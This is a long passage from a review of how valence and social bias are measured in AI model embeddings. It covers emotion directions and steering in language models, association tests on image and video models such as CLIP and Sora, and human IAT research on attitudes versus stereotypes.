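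In the local results, the effect size moved closer to zero in only 53% of cases for Llama-3.1 and 70% for Qwen2.5, and for every model it grew significantly in some categories. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-reflection reduces bias overall but amplifies it for some groups.

Another possible explanation is that the local measure divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks when the global measure falls. A 73% fall in variance leaves a standard deviation about 52% as large as before. If the local measure for a pair then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the actual gap has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.31 of the original standard deviation. Since the squares of the local measures cannot add up to more than 4 before or after, some pairs can easily rise as others fall. Llama-3.1 fits this explanation, because it had the largest global fall and the lowest share of local improvements. Comparing the raw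 gaps before and after would show whether any bias grew.

The models' answers give some independent support for a growing difference between groups. Zhang and colleagues found that, after reflection, Llama-3-8B changed its answer to neutral for 86.5% of the "heterosexual" phrases it had first labeled as contradicting common expectations, but for only 48.1% of the "homosexual" ones. The imbalance for height was larger at first, but reflection moved the answers for both "tall" and "short" toward neutral. These answers do not directly measure attitudes, because a description can be unexpected without being unpleasant.

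### Valence and arousal in newer models

Other researchers have built valence directions from text about emotions instead of seed words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the model's internal vectors over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. To reduce irrelevant variation, they also removed the leading principal components of emotionally neutral text. This is safer than removing the leading components of the emotional text, because those components might include valence.

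Sofroniew and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the 171 emotion vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with the valence ratings and the second at 0.66 with the arousal ratings. The two components broadly reproduce Russell's circle of emotions. They don't find this surprising, since even a simple embedding of the emotion words might have a similar structure.

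Their results also help explain why the choice of layer matters. They gave the model two versions of a message about a couple's anniversary party, one saying that things had been "really good" lately and the other "really hard". Early layers differed between the versions mainly at the words "good" and "hard". Late layers still differed at the identical words about the party, and differed markedly just before the model's reply. A valence score from an early layer therefore mostly reflects the word itself, while a score from a late layer also reflects the situation and what the model is about to write.

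Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a similar circle in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They calculated vectors for 27 emotions from a large set of labelled texts, then fitted valence and arousal directions to the model's own ratings of the emotion words. In Llama, positions along the valence direction correlated at 0.97 with these ratings, but this is a weak test because the researchers used the same 27 emotions to fit the direction. In a better test, on 44,728 words from the NRC VAD lexicon, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal.

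Many studies recover valence from language models more easily than arousal. Ries and colleagues found this in all three of their models, across English, Spanish, French and Mandarin. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes another study that recovered valence in two open models but found that arousal depended more on the stories used. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not provide. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) nevertheless found that both dimensions help organise the emotion representations derived from language models.

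Valence may also not follow a straight line inside a language model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found that emotion representations resemble the human valence-arousal model but have partly nonlinear structure. If valence follows a curve, a straight direction can still put words in roughly the right order while giving misleading distances between them, which can distort an effect size calculated from those distances.

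### Does changing the direction change the output?

A high correlation with human ratings shows that a researcher can read valence from a model's vectors, but the model might not use that information. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the valence direction to the model's internal vectors as it processes text and checking whether the output changes.

Sun and colleagues steered Llama while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. At full strength, steering in the pleasant direction raised the valence of the answers by 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.73. Both also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22 respectively, probably because strongly pleasant and unpleasant language tends to be more intense. Steering along valence also changed how often the model refused requests or agreed with users' opinions,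 though less consistently than steering along arousal. Steering along random directions had almost no effect on these behaviours.

The full-strength figures may be unreliable. Other software, not people, scored the valence of the answers. In the refusal tests, steering toward unpleasantness at full strength made 84% to 94% of the outputs abnormal, compared with less than 2% at under half that strength, so some of the measured fall in valence may come from broken text. The results at moderate strengths are better evidence that the direction affects the output.

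To measure Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been equal to another would win about 77% of comparisons after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly a vector had already correlated with the model's preferences, the larger its effect tended to be (r = 0.85).

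These experiments don't show whether steering affects a later choice directly or through the words the model writes. If steering makes a model describe a place as lovely, the model may choose the place because of that description. Berg and Kaiser separated the two possibilities in seven open models in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026).

Each model first wrote short passages about two zones with meaningless names, without any steering. The researchers then ran the text through the model again and added the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was identical in every condition, but the model had stored different intermediate results, which it uses when processing later words.

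In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. Stronger steering had a larger effect. The effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid, so they were not just repeating the name of the steered zone. Random directions and directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had much smaller effects.

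Berg and Kaiser also rewrote the passages to describe visits by a woman named Maya. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. Steering therefore seems to give the zone itself a positive or negative value, regardless of who visited it. This is closer to an attitude in Eagly and Chaiken's sense, an evaluation of an object, than to a mood. Neither Berg and Kaiser nor Sofroniew and colleagues take their results as evidence that models feel anything.

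Berg and Kaiser compared versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from successive stages of training. The valence direction was almost the same at every stage, but in the earliest version it had little influence on the model's choices. Most of the influence appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two models can therefore represent valence in nearly the same way but differ greatly in how much it affects what they do.

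## How is valence measured in images and video?

Association tests work on any vectors, so researchers can apply them to pictures by replacing word vectors with image vectors. They compare a photograph of a face with pictures of sunsets and coffins, where a word test would compare the name "Emily" with words like "loyal" and "filth". Some models place images and text in the same vector space, so researchers can also compare the face directly with the words.

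Image tests use the same formulas for the association score and the effect size as word tests, but pictures are harder to control than words. The expression, lighting and background in a photograph of a person can each make it more or less pleasant.

### The Image Embedding Association Test

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). To define valence with pictures, Steed and Caliskan took 11 pleasant and 11 unpleasant words from the 1986 norms that people find easy to visualise, such as "baby", "sunset", "coffin" and "vomit". They collected about five photographs for each word, mostly from Google Image Search, for a total of 55 pleasant and 55 unpleasant pictures.

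The tests used two models, both trained on 1.2 million web photographs without labels or captions. OpenAI's iGPT works with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and learns to predict the next pixel, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word. Google's SimCLRv2 learns to match two distorted versions of the same picture. Neither model uses text, so both can learn associations only from what pictures look like and what appears in them together.

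The table gives the effect sizes for the nine valence tests, with p-values in brackets. A positive number means the first group is closer to the pleasant pictures.

| Targets | Images per target | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Thin, fat people | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| Light, dark skin | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
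| Other people, Arab Muslims | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (<0.01) |
| Young, old people | 6 | 0.42 (0.24) | 0.59 (0.16) |
| Christianity, Judaism | 7 | 0.37 (0.25) | 0.36 (0.26) |
| Disabled, non-disabled people | 4 | −0.02 (0.53) | 0.38 (0.34) |
| Gay, straight people | 9 | −0.03 (0.52) | 0.04 (0.47) |
| European Americans, African Americans | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

Steed and Caliskan count any p-value below 0.1 as significant, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. By that standard, 6 of the 18 results are significant, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Only the flower test and the test of Arab Muslims are significant in both models. In the stereotype tests, both models linked men with careers and women with family, and Black people with weapons and White people with tools.

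The flower test is a weaker check than it looks because the pleasant pictures include flowers and the unpleasant ones include cockroaches. The test therefore partly compares flowers with flowers and insects with insects, and SimCLRv2 could get a large effect just by recognising objects. The pleasant pictures also include butterflies, which would reduce the effect, but butterflies look less like the average insect than cockroaches do.

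### Too few faces

Steed and Caliskan attribute the non-significant results to small samples. This is plausible for most of them, since a test with four pictures per group has only 70 possible ways to split the pictures. They ran a second race test on iGPT with 40 pictures per group, and the model associated White people with pleasantness more strongly than it did Black people (d = 1.16, p < 0.001).

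But sample size alone does not easily explain the first race test's result of −0.62. With six pictures per group, the standard error of an effect size is about √(1/6 + 1/6), or 0.58, so the two results are about three standard errors apart. The first test also used the faces from the human IAT, while the second used new pictures from image searches, so the choice of pictures probably matters as much as their number.

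The second set of pictures also allowed comparisons by race and gender together. Pictures of White women were more strongly associated with pleasantness than pictures of Black men (d = 1.46), as were pictures of White men (d = 0.88). The paper is inconsistent about White and Black women. The difference is insignificant according to the text, but the table of results lists an effect of 1.51 with p < 0.001.

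As in language models, the results depend on which layer the vectors come from. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's vectors from a middle layer, where they are most useful for recognising objects. With vectors from the final layer, the flower effect changed from 0.34 to −0.32, and the effects for weight and skin tone were no longer significant.

*Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) ran the iEAT on a network with random weights and still found significant biases in some categories. Even an untrained network gives similar vectors to pictures with similar colours and shapes, which may be enough to produce a significant result. The permutation test can show that two sets of pictures differ in their similarity to the pleasant ones, but it cannot identify the cause of the difference.

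Researchers still use the iEAT. For example, *I-CARE* (2026) adapts it to compare a text-to-image model's pictures before and after "unlearning", a procedure meant to make the model forget a concept.

### CLIP puts pictures and words in one space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose vectors end up in the same space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) describes how the training works. The model takes a batch of B pictures and their captions and calculates a similarity score s for every picture with every caption. Training then reduces this loss:

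loss = −(1/B) × Σᵢ log [exp(s(imageᵢ, captionᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(imageᵢ, captionⱼ))]

The fraction is the share a picture's own caption gets among all captions in the batch. If a picture scores 5 with its own caption and 3 with each of three other captions, the share is e⁵/(e⁵ + 3e³), or about 0.71. Training pushes this share toward 1 by moving the picture closer to its own caption and further from the others.

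CLIP is trained on pictures and their captions, without labels for how pleasant the pictures are. People often use words like "beautiful" in captions for sunsets, so training should move the vectors for sunset pictures closer to the vectors for those words. Researchers can therefore define valence for CLIP with words, pictures or both.

Before using words, it makes sense to check that CLIP's text encoder represents valence well. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compared it with GPT-2, which has the same basic design. The table gives ValNorm scores for words presented alone. The second row uses the vector of the end-of-text marker, which CLIP uses to represent the whole caption.

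| Vector | GPT-2, best layer | GPT-2, top layer | CLIP, best layer | CLIP, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Closing marker | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The most relevant figure is 0.80, the score for the closing marker's vector in the top layer, because CLIP projects only that vector into the shared space. This is slightly below the scores of good static embeddings but far above GPT-2's 0.17. CLIP's word vectors are also much less similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.24 in the top layer compared with 0.96 for GPT-2.

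Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that matching captions to pictures depends mostly on meaning, while predicting the next word also depends heavily on grammar. They acknowledge they can't tell whether the improvement comes from the pictures or from the contrastive training, in which the model picks the right match from a batch. A text-only model trained to match similar sentences might do just as well.

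The image encoder has to be tested separately. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, collected 1,544 photographs, with no people in them, of places such as offices, cafés and shrines. About 120 Japanese adults rated the valence of each photograph. The researchers trained a linear model on CLIP's vectors for 80% of the photographs and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. Over 100 random splits, it explained an average of 86.5% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93. With vectors from an image-only model of similar design, the figure was 77.6%, although that model was also trained on different pictures from CLIP's.

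The iEAT uses cosine similarity instead of a trained model. Yonekura and colleagues also tested cosines. A picture's rating correlated at 0.91 with the average rating of the five pictures most similar to it, but across all pairs of pictures, the correlation between distance in CLIP's space and difference in valence was only 0.34. Two similar cafés are usually about equally pleasant, but a café and a factory differ in many ways unrelated to valence. The iEAT compares faces with lakes and fires, which is more like comparing a café with a factory, so its cosines probably contain a lot of variation unrelated to valence.

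### Bias in 131 CLIP models

Other developers have since trained many versions of CLIP on different data. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 valence tests on 131 of these versions, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. The tests covered flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, race, gender and age. The targets and the attributes could each be pictures or text, giving four combinations. The researchers used the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated pictures from OASIS, and 25 words from each end of the NRC VAD lexicon.

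The table gives the averages and standard deviations across models and combinations. A positive number means that the first group is more pleasant.

| Targets | Average d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments, weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Flowers, insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Women, men | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| European Americans, African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Young, old people | 0.01 | 0.74 |

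Ghate and colleagues report that 79% of all results are in the same direction as human biases. But 8 of the 26 tests are about flowers or instruments, where nearly every result is in the expected direction. If all of them are, the figure for tests about social groups is only about 69%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The average for age was zero, but picture and text tests gave opposite results. Old people came out as more pleasant when both the targets and the attributes were pictures, while young people did in text. Ghate and colleagues suggest that text tests may represent old people poorly because the old-fashioned names they often use are rare in the training data. The race result also reversed when they compared photographs of people with words. Researchers who report that CLIP associates one group more with pleasantness therefore need to specify whether they used pictures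 or words to represent the group and to define valence.

The researchers then used a regression to find which features of a model predict its effect sizes. The choice of training dataset was the only significant predictor among features that included the model's design, number of parameters and dataset size. The baseline was CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a general token for "person". Compared with models trained on CC12M, the effect size was 0.61 higher for models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality, and about 0.3 to 0.4 higher for models trained on most of the other datasets.

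The regression doesn't quite support Ghate and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of filtering makes societal biases worse, because it pools the results for social groups with those for flowers and instruments. Models that did better on standard image tasks also had larger flower and instrument effects, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. Filtering for quality could therefore raise the pooled effect size partly by producing models that separate flowers from insects more clearly. For race, the correlation with performance was significant in only one of the four combinations (0.35). A separate regression on the social tests would show how much of the 0.61 comes from them.

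Ghate and colleagues describe the valence pictures as not specific to any group, but the unpleasant set includes two pictures of Ku Klux Klan rallies and the pleasant set two of babies. These four pictures could affect the race and age tests for reasons unrelated to the valence the model associates with each group. The two sets probably also differ in colour, because nine of the 25 pleasant pictures show lakes and four of the unpleasant ones show fires.

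### From pictures to video

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, extended the test to OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) has four steps:

1. Generate 30 five-second videos for each target and attribute.
2. Take a frame every quarter of a second, which gives 20 frames per video.
3. Calculate each frame's vector with CLIP's image encoder and average the 20 vectors.
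4. Apply the WEAT formulas to these averages.

Sora made the videos of people from the prompt "A video of the face of [person] on a gray background". To represent valence, it made three videos for each of ten pleasant words, such as "friend" and "heaven", and ten unpleasant words, such as "grief" and "poison". The single-target version of the test is called SC-VEAT.

To validate the method, the researchers generated videos for ten OASIS categories and compared their SC-VEAT scores with the human ratings of the original photographs. The correlation was 0.91, but they had deliberately chosen categories with extreme ratings. Five (lakes, beaches, rainbows, penguins and fireworks) have average ratings above 6 on the seven-point scale, and the other five (animal carcasses, garbage dumps, tumours, war and fire) are below 2. If we replace the ratings with 1 for the pleasant categories and 0 for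 the unpleasant ones, the correlation is still 0.91. The result shows that VEAT can distinguish very pleasant categories from very unpleasant ones, but not that it can measure smaller differences, such as those between two faces on a gray background.

| More pleasant | Less pleasant | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| Instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
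| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

The overall race effect of 1.13 is misleading without the rows below it. Among men, the gap in favour of European Americans is very large. Among women, the gap is small, not significant, and in favour of African Americans. If the four groups have similar spreads, combining them in equal numbers would give a race effect of only 0.4 to 0.5, so the videos behind the 1.13 figure probably showed mostly men.

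These results also don't show how much of the bias comes from Sora and how much from CLIP. Sora might show African American men with sterner expressions, or CLIP might place their faces further from the pleasant videos even when the expressions are equally friendly. Ghate and colleagues found that many CLIP models have valence biases of their own, so the second explanation is a serious possibility. Human ratings of how pleasant the videos are would help distinguish the two. Sun, Saxon and colleagues used human annotators, but asked them about the perceived race and gender of the people in the videos.

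Sora also made the videos that define valence, which creates another problem. Prompts like "friend", "love" and "caress" probably produce videos with people in them. If most of those people are White women, European American faces and women's faces will score as more pleasant because they look like the people in the pleasant videos. That would still be a bias in whom Sora shows, but it would not mean that Sora portrays other groups unpleasantly. Using photographs without people to define valence would remove this problem.

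### Occupations, awards and debiasing prompts

Sun, Saxon and colleagues also generated videos for 17 occupations and 7 awards. They used these in stereotype tests, where the attributes were videos of men and women, or of European Americans and African Americans. Across occupations, the gender effect correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of men among US workers, and the race effect at 0.83 with the percentage of White workers.

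A high correlation doesn't mean the videos match the workforce. Even the five occupations chosen as typically Black, including janitor and bus driver, were on average closer to European Americans (d = 0.27). The five chosen as typically White had an average effect of 0.93.

For awards, the race effect correlated at 0.99 with the percentage of laureates who are not Black. But that percentage is between 99 and 100 for five of the seven awards, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the Nobel Prizes for peace and literature.

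The researchers then added a sentence to the prompts: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version said "response" instead of "output". Both versions shifted the videos toward women and African Americans, regardless of which way the videos leaned before. The effects for occupations associated with men or White people moved closer to zero, but nurses and elementary school teachers became more strongly associated with women. Janitors and postal workers went from leaning European American to leaning African American. For the Nobel Peace Prize, the gender effect, which already leaned slightly toward women, grew from −0.10 to −0.23 and −0.26 with the two versions.

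The request apparently led Sora to show more women and Black people rather than to balance each occupation. The researchers did not use the prompts in the valence tests, so the effect on the pleasantness gap between groups is unknown.

### When clothes and smiles change the score

The videos of doctors show how a visual detail can distort a result. Human annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, but the measured gender effect was −0.04, which is close to zero. Sun, Saxon and colleagues attribute this to details such as clothing, since the doctors wore medical clothes and the men and women in the comparison videos did not. When the researchers used comparison videos of male and female doctors instead, the effect rose above 0.8.

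Facial expression, age, attractiveness or a gloomy background can change how pleasant a face seems, which can distort valence tests. If the photographs of one group contain more smiles, that group may score as more pleasant even if the model treats the groups identically. Steed and Caliskan tried to limit such differences by choosing plain backgrounds, but photographs from a search engine are not matched for expression.

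*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used artificial faces to control these details. Another team had generated 100 starting faces and made six versions of each, covering Asian, Black and White men and women, while keeping everything else, including clothing and background, as similar as possible. They varied age, smiling, lighting and pose one at a time, which gave 30 pictures of each version and 18,000 in total. Human annotators checked that each change had worked.

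Hausladen and colleagues compared each face with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", using words for traits like warmth and competence. From each cosine they subtracted the face's cosine with a neutral phrase:

score = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

The subtraction matters because CLIP already matched the neutral phrase better with Asian women's faces than with Black men's.

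Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. The scores differed most between individual faces of the same race and gender. This helps explain why a test with six faces per group is so unreliable, since replacing one or two people could change the result.

Lighting and pose probably distort a valence test less than smiling does. When the lighting changed, the scores for positive and negative words rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.93 (0.79 for pose), so much of the change should cancel out in the association score. Smiling generally raised the scores for positive words and lowered those for negative words, and these two effects add up in the association score.

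The effect of a smile also depended on the group, and Black women's scores changed the most. Their competence scores were the lowest of any group when they frowned and the highest when they smiled broadly. A test that used only frowning faces would therefore find a bias against Black women, and one that used only broad smiles would find a bias in their favor. Before drawing a general conclusion, researchers need to test several expressions as well as match expressions across groups.

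Uncontrolled photographs can hide a bias as well as create one. When Hausladen and colleagues repeated their analysis on more than 50,000 real photographs from two standard collections, the differences between groups were much less distinct, and the pattern they had found for Black women of different ages disappeared.

The artificial faces still differed slightly in brightness between groups, and the researchers did not vary attractiveness, which may have changed along with race or gender. They also tested only one version of CLIP, and words for warmth and competence do not measure valence alone.

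Whether to control for facial expression depends on the system being tested. For an image encoder like CLIP, a difference in smiling between two sets of photographs is a confound, because it comes from the photographs, not the model. But a generator like Sora produces the expressions itself, so a difference in smiling may be part of its bias. If Sora makes Black men smile less than White men when the prompt mentions only race, matching the expressions would remove the difference the researcher wants to find.

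## Does valence confound tests of stereotypes?

A stereotype test should measure whether an embedding associates a group with a particular trait or role, such as leadership. But words for a trait usually differ in pleasantness from words for its opposite: "leader", "winner" and "bold" are more pleasant than "follow", "loser" and "timid". If an embedding represents one group as more pleasant than another, that group's names will tend to be closer to the first set of words, even if the embedding has no specific association between the group and leadership. Valence is then a confound, because it varies with the trait and can produce the result by itself.

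### How valence enters the score

When every vector has length 1, a word's association score is the dot product of its vector w with a, the difference between the averages of the two attribute sets. Let v be a valence direction of length 1. Any a can be split into a part along v and a part r at right angles to v:

a = (a · v) v + r

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

s(w) = (a · v)(w · v) + r · w

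The number a · v is the valence gap between the two attribute sets, and w · v is the valence of the word. The last term contains everything else, including the trait itself. The difference between two groups' average scores splits in the same way:

difference in score = (a · v) × (difference in valence) + remainder

Suppose a test contrasts words for power with words for weakness, and a · v is 0.3 because the power words are more pleasant. If one group's valence is 0.10 higher than the other's, the first term is 0.03. If the remainder is 0.01, the groups' scores differ by 0.04, three quarters of which comes from valence. If the remainder is −0.03, the scores are equal, even though the embedding links the group with lower valence more strongly with power apart from valence.

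If a has length 1, valence has a weight of 0.3 and the rest of the test direction has a weight of √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95. For valence to supply three quarters of the score, as in the first case, the groups must differ almost ten times as much in valence as in the rest. The objection is therefore strongest when a test finds a small effect for two groups that differ greatly in pleasantness.

Neither the effect size nor the p-value separates valence from stereotype. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales both terms equally, and the permutation test checks only whether the groups differ along the direction a, regardless of what a contains.

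The algebra also doesn't determine whether the valence term is an error, because being good is part of what "kind" means. Writers may describe a group as kind, which moves its names toward pleasant words in general, or they may write warmly about the group overall, which moves its names toward "kind". Only the second is strictly a confound, but both can produce the same numbers.

### Matching words for pleasantness

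Psychologists found this problem in the IAT before anyone tested embeddings. In *Implicit Self-Concept and Evaluative Implicit Gender Stereotypes*, Rudman, Greenwald and McGhee (2001) asked 46 men and 57 women to sort male and female names together with words for power and weakness. The men were 155 milliseconds faster on average when male names shared a key with power words, but for the women the difference was only 5 milliseconds. In a second test, with warm and cold words, the women were 169 milliseconds faster when female names shared a key with warm words, while the men were 56 milliseconds faster when male names did.

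Each sex made the association that flattered it. A separate group of 62 people confirmed that some of the words were more flattering than others. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), they rated the power words at 5.37 on average and the weak words at 2.85. Warm words averaged 6.15 and cold words 2.29.

For the next experiment, with 24 men and 27 women, the researchers chose strong and weak words with similar valence. One test used unpleasant words such as "violent" and "feeble", another used neutral ones such as "loud" and "quiet", and a third used pleasant ones such as "mighty" and "gentle". The women's average effect size rose from 0.04 in the first experiment to 0.85. The men's effect was large both times (1.19, then 1.33), so the difference between the sexes fell from 1.16 to 0.48. The unmatched words seem to have hidden a stereotype, as in the example with a remainder of −0.03.

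But the new words also differed in meaning. The first list was mostly about social power, with words like "leader", "command" and "follow". In the second experiment, four of the nine words on each side were the same in every test: "strong", "large", "solid" and "steel" against "weak", "small", "thin" and "twig". A woman can easily associate men with size and physical strength without associating them with leadership, so matching for valence may explain only part of the rise.

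Another experiment avoids this difficulty by contrasting power with warmth, using pleasant words for both. Men and women showed similar effects, of 147 and 164 milliseconds, which fits the idea that the sexes differ little when neither trait is unflattering. However, men's scores could come mainly from linking men with power, and women's from linking women with warmth, as in the first experiment.

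Rudman and colleagues also tested whether self-esteem explains the flattering associations, and it does not seem to. Among 62 students, scores on the self-esteem IAT had almost no correlation with scores on the gender and power IAT. People who linked themselves with power did tend to link their own sex with it, though among women this was not quite significant. The experiment did not measure how much people liked men and women as groups, the variable that matters most for the confound.

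### How separate are attitudes and stereotypes in people?

Valence doesn't seem to drive every stereotype test. If it did, people's scores on attitude and stereotype tests should rise and fall together, but they barely did in *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias* (Amodio and Devine, 2006). White students took two IATs with the same photographs of Black and White men. One used pleasant and unpleasant words. The other used "mental" words, such as "math" and "scientist", and "physical" words, such as "athletic" and "dance", to test the common American stereotype that Black people are athletic and rhythmic but less intelligent. The 148 students in the main analysis showed both biases on average, but the two scores correlated at only 0.06. In two smaller studies, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.02.

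The two tests also predicted different behaviour. In the second study, students read an essay by a Black student. Those with higher stereotype scores rated him as more lazy, dishonest and unintelligent, while those with higher attitude scores were less keen to befriend him. In the third, students took the IATs weeks before they came in expecting to work with a Black partner, who was in fact fictitious. Stereotype scores predicted how well they expected him to do on trivia compared with academic questions, while attitude scores predicted how far they sat from a coat and backpack that were supposedly his.

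The ratings of the essay writer are evidence against a simple valence explanation. "Lazy" and "dishonest" are insults, so if the ratings only expressed dislike, the attitude test should have predicted them better than the stereotype test did. But these studies analysed data from only 31 and 21 people. In a sample of 21, the effect of 0.44 for seating distance is compatible with a true effect almost anywhere from zero to 0.7.

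The choice of stereotype matters even more. Amodio and Devine also prepared tests for poor and wealthy, hostile and friendly, and lazy and motivated, but set them aside because the words were too evaluative. Their results show that stereotypes with little valence can be separate from attitudes.

The table compares the attribute words in the two projects. The last column shows the gap between the average ratings divided by the length of the rating scale, because one project used a seven-point scale and the other a nine-point scale.

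| Attribute sets | Average ratings | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, unpleasant | 7.93, 1.75 (out of 9) | 77% |
| Warm, cold | 6.15, 2.29 (out of 7) | 64% |
| Powerful, weak | 5.37, 2.85 (out of 7) | 42% |
| Mental, physical | 7.06, 6.22 (out of 9) | 11% |

By this measure, a test of warmth is largely an attitude test. The word lists also overlap. Rudman and colleagues use "love" as a warm word, Amodio and Devine use it as a pleasant word, and the self-esteem test includes "warmth" among its pleasant words. A valence direction built from such words points partly toward warmth, so the decomposition would count some of a real warmth stereotype as valence.

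Kurdi, Ryan and Banaji (2017) reported a more extreme case in a conference abstract, *Implicit Stereotypes Reflect Implicit Attitudes*. White Americans linked White people with "athletic" and Black people with "wimpy", the reverse of the well-known stereotype. The mental–physical test also involves athleticism but gave the opposite result, probably because "wimpy" is an insult and "mental" isn't. When the alternative to a good trait is a bad one, how much people like a group can outweigh what they believe about it. The abstract doesn't report effect sizes.

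*The relationship between implicit intergroup attitudes and beliefs* (Kurdi et al., 2019) combined correlational, experimental and archival evidence and concluded that there are "tight connections" between implicit attitudes and beliefs. Self-reported attitudes and beliefs diverge more often, perhaps because people who stop to think can admit that a group they dislike is clever.

This conclusion conflicts less with the correlation of 0.06 than it seems to. In the experiment described in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (2024), both traits were positive by design, but implicit attitudes still accounted for about 4% of the variance in implicit stereotypes, a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation of 0.06 came from a sample of 148, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.22, which includes 0.2. Noise in response times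 also lowers such correlations. If each IAT had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would be observed as 0.2.

### Does liking a group create a stereotype?

Correlations can't show whether liking a group leads people to credit it with good traits or the other way round. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The 'Conceptual Distance Effect' in the Causal Effects Under Experimental Manipulation*, tested both directions with invented groups. Chinese students saw names from one fictional planet next to pleasant pictures and names from another next to unpleasant ones. The pictures were unrelated to the inhabitants' traits. The students then rated both groups from 1 to 5.

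| Trait | Group with pleasant pictures | Group with unpleasant pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.15 | 2.50 |
| Morality | 3.88 | 2.79 |
| Competence | 3.44 | 3.45 |

Valence alone produced beliefs about warmth and morality. The students knew nothing else about the groups, so they may have guessed what the researchers wanted, but a general wish to please them would probably have raised the competence ratings too.

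In the other direction, information about any of the three traits changed how much students liked a group, though competence had the weakest effect. A link between valence and a trait can therefore be partly a confound and partly a consequence of the stereotype. Yang and colleagues argue that the effects are stronger for traits that people see as closer in meaning to "good" and "bad". They also suggest that the mental–physical test was unrelated to attitudes because its trait words were neutral.

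The competence result does not carry over to embeddings. The students' liking did not affect their competence ratings, even though the competence words also had positive and negative ends. In the formula, however, valence enters the cosine score whenever a · v differs from zero, so a test that contrasts "intelligent" with "stupid" would partly measure valence in a model even if it did not in people.

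### Correlated meanings in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) provide evidence on how far trait directions in models overlap with valence. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, they studied the fixed input vectors of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They took 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and built a direction for each from ten pairs of opposites. They calculated the cosine between each of 301 words and every direction. For comparison, they used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated the same words, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale.

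In the Gemma models, which the main analysis covers, the correlation between the cosines and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The first three principal components explained 40% to 55% of the variance across all 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three components would explain about 11%. The first component was evaluation, with good–bad as its strongest scale in all three sizes of Gemma. The second, running from "plain" to "spicy", was closer to vibrancy than to Osgood's potency, and the third resembled his activity. Llama and Qwen gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

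The size of the first component depends partly on which scales the researchers included. A list with more scales like kind–cruel makes evaluation look larger. The researchers used 28 scales after dropping 12 others, including liberal–conservative.

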